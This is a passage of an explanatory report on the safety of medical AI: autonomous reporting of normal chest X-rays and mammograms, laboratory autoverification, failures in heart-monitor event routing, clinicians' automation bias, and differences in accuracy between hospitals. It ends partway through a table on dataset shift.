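Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, described six weeks of using the software red dot at two English trusts. It was made by Behold.ai, which employed most of the authors, and it processed 4,654 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. With the threshold adjusted afterwards to clear 20% of the X-rays, the software classified 930 as normal. Radiologists disagreed with 36 of these classifications but judged none of the abnormalities clinically significant. Nine of the 36 were poor images, and ten showed long-standing or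 harmless features of the bones, such as old rib fractures.

The trusts received the software's result within seconds. A radiologist then checked every X-ray it had classified as normal, and 99.3% of these checks were done within 24 hours. This gives the doctor a quick answer and still catches a miss soon afterwards, but it saves far less radiologist time than leaving the scans unread. The researchers did not have the other 3,724 X-rays read again, so they could not calculate the software's sensitivity.

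Nash and colleagues also cite a 2024 prospective study of a system that sorts chest X-rays. They report sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67% across that study and the first Danish one. They still call for prospective testing in every population and type of hospital where such software would be used. They also point out that a correct "normal" result can mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray shows nothing, and a radiologist who knows the history can recommend one.

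### Vara's certification for mammograms

In September 2026 Vara received a CE certification that lets its software report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read all remaining mammograms, MedTech Dive reports. The certification covers only organised population screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

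Vara attributes the approval largely to a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if performance signals go outside set limits. The company presents this system as a way to meet EU requirements for human oversight. Programmes may use the new mode only if national screening guidelines allow it, and Vara does not expect them to adopt it immediately.

### What PRAIM tested

Vara bases its case mainly on PRAIM, a study it funded. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose whether to use Vara's software. If at least one of them did, the examination counted in the AI group, which included 260,739 women.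 The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

The software tagged scans with very low scores as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for very suspicious scans. If the radiologist called such a scan normal, an alert marked the suspicious area for the radiologist, who could then change the reading. PRAIM therefore tested double reading by radiologists with software support, and a radiologist read every mammogram.

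Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

These rates include a statistical correction. Some radiologists had used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put relatively more cancers in the control group. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction accounts for about half of the difference. The researchers tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

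### Cancers among the scans tagged normal

PRAIM provides some indirect evidence about releasing scans unread, because radiologists read the scans that the software had tagged normal. They found 45 cancers among these 262,055 scans, which were 56.7% of the total. They found 2,881 cancers in the whole study, so 98.4% were in scans that the software would have left to human readers. If the programme had released the tagged scans unread, it would have missed those 45 cancers, or about 10 per 100,000 women screened, which is between the 6 and 18 in the earlier example.

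The true number of cancers in the tagged scans is higher because PRAIM had not yet counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed when women develop symptoms after a normal result and before their next screening. In the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, four of the six studies that measured missed cancers included interval cancers.

Interval cancers among the scans the software tagged as normal would count as its misses. Most would not be extra harm from reporting scans without a radiologist's review, however, because radiologists had also read those scans and found nothing.

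A more worrying possibility is that the tag itself made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged scans, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 in 107,164, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 61 cancers across all the tagged scans instead of 45. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the difference may have another cause. But it is a reason to treat 10 per 100,000 as a low estimate.

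The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The higher detection rate does not strongly support releasing scans unread, because the extra cancers come from the safety-net alerts. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting one of these alerts. A programme could keep the alerts, continue to read every scan, and also find the 20 cancers in the tagged group.

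Vara also updated the software ten times during the study and changed the models themselves three times. A programme considering the autonomous mode would need results for the version it plans to use.

### MASAI and the removal of one reader

In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a system in which software decided whether one or two would read each scan. Eisemann and colleagues report that about 20% more cancers were detected in the software group, and that its recall rate was 2.2%, compared with 2.0% in the standard group.

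Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not show that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial's follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers. The software group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the group with two readers had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new system was no worse.

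This trial provides better evidence than PRAIM because it was randomised and its follow-up included cancers that screening had missed. It supports replacing one of two readers for most mammograms. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and could find a cancer that the software had scored as low risk, so the trial does not show what would happen without that radiologist.

### Comparing the software's misses with human misses

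Radiologists also miss disease, so mistakes alone are not enough reason to reject software. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used software to compare X-rays with their reports in 25,104 examinations. An external radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and confirmed 47 clinically relevant findings missing from the reports, or 0.2% of examinations. In mammography, Eisemann and colleagues cite evidence that software detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that are visible in hindsight on the earlier scan.

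That 0.2% covers all chest X-rays, including difficult ones, while the 0.15% in Birmingham covers only those that were easiest for the software to classify as normal. Radiologists would probably also do better than their average on those scans, so the lower figure doesn't show that ChestLink is at least as safe as a radiologist. A useful comparison must use the same scans and, as the Danish results show, account for how serious the misses are.

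The PRAIM study allows a rough version of this comparison for mammography. The table covers the AI group and shows the hours one reader would need at the study's average reading speeds.

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Women recalled per cancer found | 95 | 6 |
| Average reading time | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
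| Reading hours per cancer found | 84 | 1.2 |

With two readers, finding each cancer in the tagged group took about 168 hours of radiologists' time. The radiologists also recalled 1,885 women from this group who turned out not to have cancer. These figures are a serious argument for releasing such results unread in a country short of radiologists, especially if the radiologists would use the time to examine women with symptoms who are now waiting.

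The case for releasing scans unread is weaker in a programme that has enough radiologists or would use the software to employ fewer of them. Women whose cancers the software missed would then be diagnosed later, while the main benefits would be savings for the programme and fewer false alarms. The average number of cancers found could still rise, as in PRAIM's calculation, but the safety net would help different women from those harmed by unread release.

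The average may also change once radiologists stop seeing easy scans. Nash and colleagues warn that a worklist full of difficult cases could tire radiologists, and that they may lose confidence in calling a scan normal if they rarely see normal scans. PRAIM's calculation assumes that they would read the remaining scans as well as before.

To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign mammograms that the software tags as normal either to two radiologists or to immediate release, then count the cancers in both groups over the next few years. The trial would have to be very large because, at the rate in PRAIM, radiologists would find only about 17 cancers in every 100,000 tagged scans. Germany could still run one, since its screening programme runs more than 250,000 examinations a month on Vara's software, which would probably tag over half of them as normal.

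## Automatic release and routing of laboratory and heart-monitor results

Laboratories began releasing results without anyone reading them long before hospitals tried this with scans. In autoverification, a laboratory's computer sends a test result to the patient's record if it passes rules that the laboratory's medical staff have written and tested. The Zhongshan laboratory described in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* introduced such a system in 2012, ten years before ChestLink received its CE mark. The main argument for autoverification is that technologists have to judge large numbers of reports quickly and make mistakes when they tire.

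Autoverification traditionally uses fixed rules rather than a learned model. But a wrong result that passes the rules reaches the patient without human review, just as a missed case of retinopathy does.

### How a laboratory computer checks a result

The laboratory in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* applied five kinds of rule to blood-clotting tests. The computer confirmed that the analyser had raised no error flag and had passed quality control, in which it measures material of known concentration. It held back critical values, which are dangerous enough to need urgent attention, and any result outside a set range. A "delta check" held back results that differed too much from the patient's previous one. Some laboratories also check whether damaged red cells or fat in the sample could have distorted the result.

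The set range works like a model's threshold, and laboratories choose it in different ways. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) compared three options on about 3.2 million results: the reference range for healthy people, that range widened by the allowable measurement error, and the 2nd to 98th percentiles of results. The first option leaves hospital technologists with many results to review, because many hospital patients are sick and fall outside the healthy range. The percentile option passes about 96% of the results it was based on, however many of them are abnormal.

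The share that laboratories release automatically depends on whether they count individual results or whole samples. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, 71.1% of individual results passed, but only 21% of tubes had every result pass. The clotting laboratory released about 79% of whole samples, although each of its four tests passed more than 90% of the time. If the four had failed independently, about 75% of samples would have passed in the first month, close to the 78% that did. A technologist is therefore quite likely to look at at least one result from a patient who has many tests.

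### Evidence on wrong releases

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a thyroid laboratory's check of its own system during a trial run. The system passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the passed specimens and found none that the system should have held.

Finding no mistakes in 151 checks is reassuring about common errors, but rare ones could have been missed, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. The system passed 43,224 specimens in the next three months, so a rate that high would have meant roughly 850 wrong releases.

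In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual practice of comparing the computer's decisions with those of staff is slow and subjective and cannot provide continuous evaluation, so they built software to do the checking. Such software can confirm that the rules work as intended, but not that the blood in the tube came from the person named on the label.

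### A wrong result that passes every check

Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on two patients' blood samples, and the doctor has ordered only a potassium test for each. The first patient's potassium has risen from 4.4 mmol/L yesterday to 6.4, which is high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The second patient's is 4.1. The laboratory's computer automatically releases results between 3.5 and 5.1 if they have changed by less than 1.0 since the last test, so it releases the second patient's 4.1 under the first patient's name.

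| Check | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser measured its control material correctly | Pass |
| Instrument flags | None | Pass |
| Plausible range, 3.5 to 5.1 | 4.1 | Pass |
| Change from last result, under 1.0 | 0.3 lower | Pass |

The computer releases a normal result for a patient who needs urgent treatment. The analyser's value of 4.1 is correct for the blood it measured.

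The only clue to the error is the other tube's potassium result of 6.4, which the computer holds under the second patient's name. A technologist calls the ward, and a repeat test comes back at 4.1. Staff may then conclude that the original sample was damaged, a common cause of falsely high potassium. The first patient's result stands unless someone asks whose blood was in the tube.

A technologist who saw only the first patient's numbers would have released them too. The thyroid laboratory's review could have missed a swap for the same reason, so its finding of no errors is not evidence that mix-ups are rare.

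A machine-learning model can help when the laboratory runs several tests on one tube. Developers train it on past results, or on technologists' past decisions to release or hold results, and it then evaluates a patient's results together. For example, sodium, creatinine, albumin and haemoglobin might each change overnight by slightly less than their separate limits. Fixed rules would pass all four, but a model could learn that this combination of changes is rare in one person and hold the sample as a possible mix-up. It would help little in the potassium example, which has only one number to compare. A model trained on technologists' decisions may also learn their mistakes.

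### How heart-monitor software selects what technicians see

Doctors use outpatient heart monitors to look for irregular rhythms that come and go. The patient wears a patch at home that records the heart's electrical signal (ECG). A patch worn for 14 days produces 336 hours of recording, and nobody watches it all as it arrives. Software picks out possible rhythm problems and sends them to a monitoring centre, where a technician reviews them and alerts the doctor if they are serious enough.

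A technician can't review an event that the software doesn't send. The software may fail to recognise the rhythm, or it may recognise it but fail to pass it on. The second failure is a routing fault, which can affect many patients even when the detection software works perfectly.

### The Philips recall

Philips and its subsidiary Braemar Manufacturing run a heart-monitoring service for patients across the United States. The service's software receives ECG events from wearable devices and is supposed to route them to cardiology technicians, but from July 2022 to July 2024 it did not route some of them. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), a step called "Secondary Analysis" had been disabled, so no technician reviewed these events for inclusion in reports.

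Some of the events met the criteria for alerting the patient's doctor. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, abnormally fast rhythms from the upper or lower chambers, and blocks in the signal between them. The agency knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. It placed the recall in its most serious class.

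It is not clear whether the detection software was machine-learned. The FDA describes the episodes as "algorithm-identified", which could refer to hand-written rules or a trained model, but does suggest that software had recognised at least some of the dangerous rhythms. The recorded fault was in the configuration, where an analysis step had been switched off. Philips (2025) also calls it a "software configuration issue". The FDA gives the cause as "use error", though it can revise that finding until the recall ends.

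The recall entry lists about 130,000 items in commerce, 41,282 customers and one copy of the software. Since there was only one copy, the 130,000 probably refers to patients' prescriptions. One wrong setting in that copy could affect patients of doctors all over the country, whereas a careless technician would miss only events on her own screen.

The fault lasted two years, although Philips says it found the problem itself and acted quickly on signals from its monitoring of the product. Its letter to customers is dated 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. A patient monitored in July 2022 could have waited 29 months before their doctor learned that the report might be incomplete.

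In the letter, Philips let doctors choose whether to have the recordings of all, some or none of their affected patients reprocessed. Doctors who accepted would get a summary of any changes, but Philips would not use its routine channels to alert them to newly found urgent events. It also left doctors to inform patients. If a doctor chose "none", an episode the service had missed might never be found, so the injury count could be too low. The count could also include some injuries that an earlier alert would not have prevented, because a report of harm does not establish its cause.

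### iRhythm's transmission limit

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that sends heart events to a monitoring centre through a small wireless device. Medical Device Network describes the company's analysis software, ZEUS, as AI-powered. But the main problem in the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) was a simple counter. The device could transmit 100 events that the patient triggered by hand and 500 that it detected automatically. Once it reached either limit, it stopped sending events of that type.

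The doctor's instructions did not mention the limit. A small alert appeared on reports when a device was close to the limit, with no explanation of what the alert meant or what to do. Patients received no warning.

In 2022, FDA inspectors found 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that went unreported to doctors during the monitoring period because of the limit. One patient had 32 minutes of a dangerous fast rhythm and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Another died after a series of abnormal rhythms. The doctor had asked for immediate notice of such events but received it eight days afterwards. The warning letter links two deaths to complaints about the limit. The delays left the doctors no chance to intervene, though prompt notice might not have saved these patients, since some of the rhythms can kill within minutes.

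The limit was most likely to affect the patients with the most events. A patient with fewer than 35 automatic events a day would not reach 500 in two weeks, but one with 100 a day would reach it after five days and have no automatic alerts for the other nine. That patient could still trigger a transmission by hand, but not while unconscious. False alarms presumably count towards the limit too, so a more sensitive model could make the alerts stop sooner.

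Staff at the monitoring centre also could not open heart-rhythm data from patients whose registration was incomplete, even though the device had recorded and sent it. In some cases only billing or insurance details were missing. According to the FDA, iRhythm had known about this problem since 2017.

iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was a design limitation, not a defect, and that Medicare billing rules required the registration details. The FDA replied that devices were reaching the limit more often than the design intended, and that a monitor does not serve its purpose if nobody can read its data. The FDA's position seems right, especially since iRhythm marketed the device for "high-risk patients" when the FDA had cleared it only for patients who did not need real-time monitoring. iRhythm also learned of the two deaths in October 2021, but the FDA did not receive reports of them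 until 11 and 13 months later.

iRhythm's device kept recording after it stopped transmitting, so the missed episodes appeared in the doctor's final report at the end of the monitoring period. Philips's reports, however, could omit the episodes entirely, and the doctor had no later document to correct the omission.

### How far iRhythm has resolved the matter

iRhythm began correcting its instructions in 2022, and the FDA classed this as a recall. In autumn 2024 the agency cleared the device's earlier design changes and then a second set of design and labelling changes, MedTech Dive reported. The Zio AT stayed on sale throughout.

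The warning letter was still open in August 2026. iRhythm (2026) told investors that it had finished its corrective work and an outside audit, and was waiting for the FDA to return. It has also agreed to pay $45 million to shareholders who say it misled them about the device, though it denies wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* set a hearing on final approval for 5 November 2026.

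iRhythm plans to launch a new detection algorithm in the first half of 2027, which it expects to cut technicians' review time by up to half. That would make correct selection and routing even more important, because technicians would have less time to notice that something is missing.

### Why accuracy figures miss these faults

A test of a model's sensitivity on stored recordings covers only the step in which the model turns a recording into an answer, but a patient also depends on everything that happens before and after that step.

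| Step | What can go wrong | Would a test on stored recordings detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the rhythm | The model misses it | Yes |
| Transmit the event | The device has reached its limit | No |
| Open the patient's data | The registration is incomplete | No |
| Route the event to a technician | Someone has disabled a step in the live service | No |

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one serious episode, and the model has a sensitivity of 98%. It recognises 980 of them. If the service then fails to route 5% of those episodes, technicians see 931, and the sensitivity of the whole service is about 93%. Retesting the model alone would still give 98%. Improving the model to 99% would add only nine or ten episodes, while repairing the routing would add 49.

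The FDA raised one concern about detection at iRhythm, which had adjusted an algorithm in 2019 without seeking a new clearance. The agency wanted clinical data showing that the change had not made detection worse. Such data would not have shown whether a device had stopped transmitting.

A company has to test the live service from end to end to find routing faults. It can send in a recording of a known dangerous rhythm and check that an alert reaches a doctor on time. It can also compare the number of events that enter the service each day with the number that technicians open. At Philips, a daily count might have exposed the problem within weeks, depending on how large a share of events went missing. Laboratories need a similar check on the proportion of results they release automatically. If someone accidentally turned off the delta check, more results would pass and reports would go out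 faster, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

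## Clinician review that fails to catch the error

The technicians in the Philips recall never received the heart events they should have reviewed. In other cases, a clinician opens the scan or record with the software's answer on the screen and still approves a wrong result. This happens most when the clinician and the software tend to miss the same patients.

### How much protection a reader adds

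Suppose 1,000 people have a disease. The software misses 10% of them, a reader working alone would miss 15%, and a case gets further tests if either the software or the reader flags it.

| What the reader does with the 100 cases the software missed | Cases that pass both | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 15%, as with any other case (independent errors) | 15 | 1.5% |
| Misses 60% | 60 | 6% |
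| Always agrees with the software | 100 | 10% |

A hospital that multiplies the two miss rates expects 15 missed patients. If its readers behave as in the second row, it has 60.

The software and the clinician can make the same error because a case is hard for both, such as a small tumour hidden in dense breast tissue, or because of automation bias, the clinician's tendency to defer to the software. Hiding the software's answer from the clinician would help with automation bias but would not make the tumour easier to see.

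*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial that separated the two causes by having pathologists diagnose cases with and without software. The software showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so the software may not have caused the error. In the other 12, the unassisted diagnosis was right. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so when the software was wrong and the unassisted diagnosis was right, pathologists switched to the software's wrong answer at least 30% of the time.

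### Wrong ratings and missing marks on mammograms

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

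| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice, because every reading came with a suggestion and the correct suggestions presumably helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But the high error rate may have made the effect look smaller, because readers who see a mistake in every third or fourth case have more reason to be suspicious than readers whose software has been right for months.

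A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real software product and measured what readers do when it marks nothing. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer pauses of the gaze on these images when the software was on, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it.

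The readers' miss rate on these cancers therefore rose from 29% to 61%, close to the second row of the first table. If software misses 10% of cancers, the software and the reader would both miss about 2.9% of cancers when the reader cannot see the software's output, and about 6.1% when the reader can. The study was small, and the researchers had filled the image set with the software's errors. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers also had little experience with such software. The size of the increase may not carry over to a screening clinic, but the increase itself is hard to dismiss, since the readers had seen the images before and might have been expected to do better the second time.

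Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against missing marks. In Taib's study, the readers correctly dismissed 39% of the healthy cases that the software had marked, compared with 21% when they read alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. When the software marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. An expert can check the spot that a mark points to, but when there is no mark, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as before.

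### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors also consult large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about difficult diagnoses. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could ask ChatGPT for help. Physicians who received suggestions with serious, deliberate mistakes in three of the cases scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

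All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not prevent the effect. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the advice.

A randomised study cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations from the software do not reliably prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

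Wrong advice from people can also mislead physicians. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's report before looking at the scan is therefore not fully independent either.

### Unflagged cases in the queue, and reports written in advance

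Triage software can delay a diagnosis even when the radiologist reads every scan correctly. Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes on each head scan, and a patient with a bleed in the brain is tenth in the queue. Without software, the radiologist opens the scan after 54 minutes. If the software flags the bleed and moves the scan to the front, the patient waits almost no time. But if it misses the bleed and moves four later scans ahead, the patient is behind 13 scans and waits 78 minutes. Each flagged scan that arrives in the meantime adds another six minutes. False alarms therefore lengthen the wait for patients whose bleeds the software misses, as well as wasting the radiologist's time.

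Most patients with a bleed still benefit if the software's sensitivity is high. A trial in stroke care found a similar benefit when hospitals used software to detect blocked brain arteries and alert the team through a group message. Among the 243 patients who had a clot removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with this system, according to Sánchez. The trial tested the software and the messaging together, so either could explain the improvement. The average also excludes anyone who never had the procedure because the software missed the blockage. Hospitals could limit the delay for unflagged scans by setting a maximum wait, after which a scan moves to the front of the queue whatever its score.

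Draft reports carry a different risk because they are easier to accept than to correct. When ChestLink drafts a normal report at Vestre Viken, the radiologist can accept it by signing, but to reject it must notice the abnormality, delete the draft and write a new report. Dratsch's experiment, in which readers also started from a proposed answer, suggests that the draft could sway the radiologist's judgment.

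Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the doctors do not seem to have copied its text wholesale. However, the comparison was not designed to show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, and rare mistakes would barely change the notes as a whole.

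### False alerts and time per case

A clinician who receives many false alerts learns to dismiss them quickly, and may then dismiss a correct one. This habit, called alert fatigue, is a reasonable response to experience. In an outside test of Epic's sepsis alerts, for instance, about 88% were false.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the Dutch study that turned up 47 relevant findings missing from chest X-ray reports, the software flagged 5,289 of the 25,104 examinations (21.1%), so only one flag in 113 led to such a finding. A radiologist employed by the manufacturer checked all the flags in under five hours, at about three seconds each. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47 findings and rejected the others, mainly because the finding was not clearly there or was already known from earlier images, which the manufacturer's radiologist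 could not see.

Three seconds may be enough to dismiss a flag when the software has plainly misread the report. In a sample of the flagged reports, nearly 18% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding. But the hospitals received only the 47 selected cases, so nobody checked the 5,242 that the reviewer had dismissed. If the reviewer missed a small tumour at that speed, the study counted the flag as false.

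The reviewer still needed little time, averaging less than nine minutes for each confirmed finding. The 35 confirmed findings included 25 lung nodules and six collapsed lungs. A hospital could use some of the time saved to have another radiologist recheck a few hundred of the dismissed flags, chosen at random.

More marks on an image also slow the reader down. In Taib's study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. This would take a better model, because lowering the threshold for marking an image reduces missed cancers but adds marks.

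Short reading times may also make automation bias worse, though the evidence is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases under a strict definition. The bias was no more common under time pressure, but there were too few affected cases to rule out an effect. Participants under pressure did move closer to the software's wrong answers.

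### Loss of skill

In the opening example, the reader's own miss rate was fixed at 15%. That rate may rise if clinicians come to rely on software and practise less without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises.

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced software to highlight adenomas during colonoscopy. It compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

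There are serious objections to reading this observational study as proof of lost skill. The patients examined without software in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and the season or another change at the centres could have affected the detection rate. With only 19 endoscopists, a change in how a few of them worked could also have affected it. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The endoscopists may have searched less carefully after growing used to a screen that marked growths for them, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

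If the drop is real, endoscopists would find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examine without software. A centre that uses the software for every patient might still find more adenomas overall. The loss would matter when the system fails, when a doctor works somewhere without it, or when a patient has an abnormality it was not built to detect. Researchers could check whether the drop is real by randomly assigning endoscopists to different amounts of software use and testing all of them without it at regular intervals.

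### Why assisted readers can still do better overall

Software also helped readers in several trials. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of colonoscopy in which software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. In the lung pathology trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with software and 32 became less accurate. In MASAI, readers also found more breast cancers with software support.

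Other results are less clear. Hall (2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. Software raised their AUC by 4% and drew their gaze to suspicious areas, but it did not change their sensitivity or specificity. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

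Software can help readers find more cancers overall while making them much worse at finding the ones it misses. Of the same 1,000 patients, the reader alone would miss 150. At the rates in Taib's study, 29 of these would be among the 100 that the software misses, and the other 121 among the 900 that it flags. With the software on, the reader misses 61 of the 100. If the reader accepts every correct flag, the total missed falls from 150 to 61. The reader still misses fewer cancers than they would alone unless they dismiss about a tenth or more of the correct flags. But the software leaves 32 of those 61 patients worse off, because the same reader would have found their disease without it.

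### Reading first, and other remedies

One way to keep the reader independent is to have them record an answer before seeing the software's. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection available. PRAIM's safety net worked roughly this way: its alert appeared only after a radiologist had called a suspicious scan normal. The Dutch X-ray software went further and ran only after the radiologist had signed the report.

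A direct test with a language model did not find that clinicians did better when they assessed the case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the software's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference below about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the software's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

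The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it mostly measured how much clinicians gained from good suggestions, and seeing those first is no disadvantage. It also showed that a chatbot's second opinion can repeat the clinician's own. Clinicians who went first usually pasted their answers into the chat. In a sample of these cases, the software's list was meant to be independent but included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the software went first. A doctor can get an independent opinion by giving the chatbot the patient's findings without the suspected diagnosis.

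Warnings about individual answers may help physicians catch a model's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But other models may recognise planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models learned from similar text and make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer.

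*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that stays silent when it is unsure. Wrong advice did less harm overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. They may have taken silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. A message such as "no assessment, read as usual" might prevent this, but it needs testing.

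Dratsch has also suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A signature alone is poor evidence that a clinician feels accountable. A hospital also can't learn much from how often its clinicians overrule the software, because a rate near zero could mean that they accept everything or that the software is nearly always right. If the hospital records each reader's answer before and after the software's output appears, and later compares both with the confirmed diagnosis, it can count how many times the software led a reader to change a right answer to a wrong one.

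## Why accuracy falls from one hospital to another

Two hospitals can run the same version of a model with the same settings and get different miss rates, because their patients, equipment and working habits differ. A hospital that has not tested the model on its own patients can rely only on the manufacturer's figure.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x stand for the model's input, such as an image or a set of blood results, and y for whether the patient has the disease. P(x) is how often each kind of input turns up at a hospital, and P(y) is the prevalence of the disease there. The model is trained to estimate P(y | x), the chance that a patient with input x has the disease.

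| What differs at the new hospital | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or equipment: P(x) | P(y given x) | A model built on X-rays from fixed machines receives many from portable ones, which staff use for patients too ill to stand |
| Disease frequency: P(y) | P(x given y) | A test developed in a specialist clinic moves to a screening programme |
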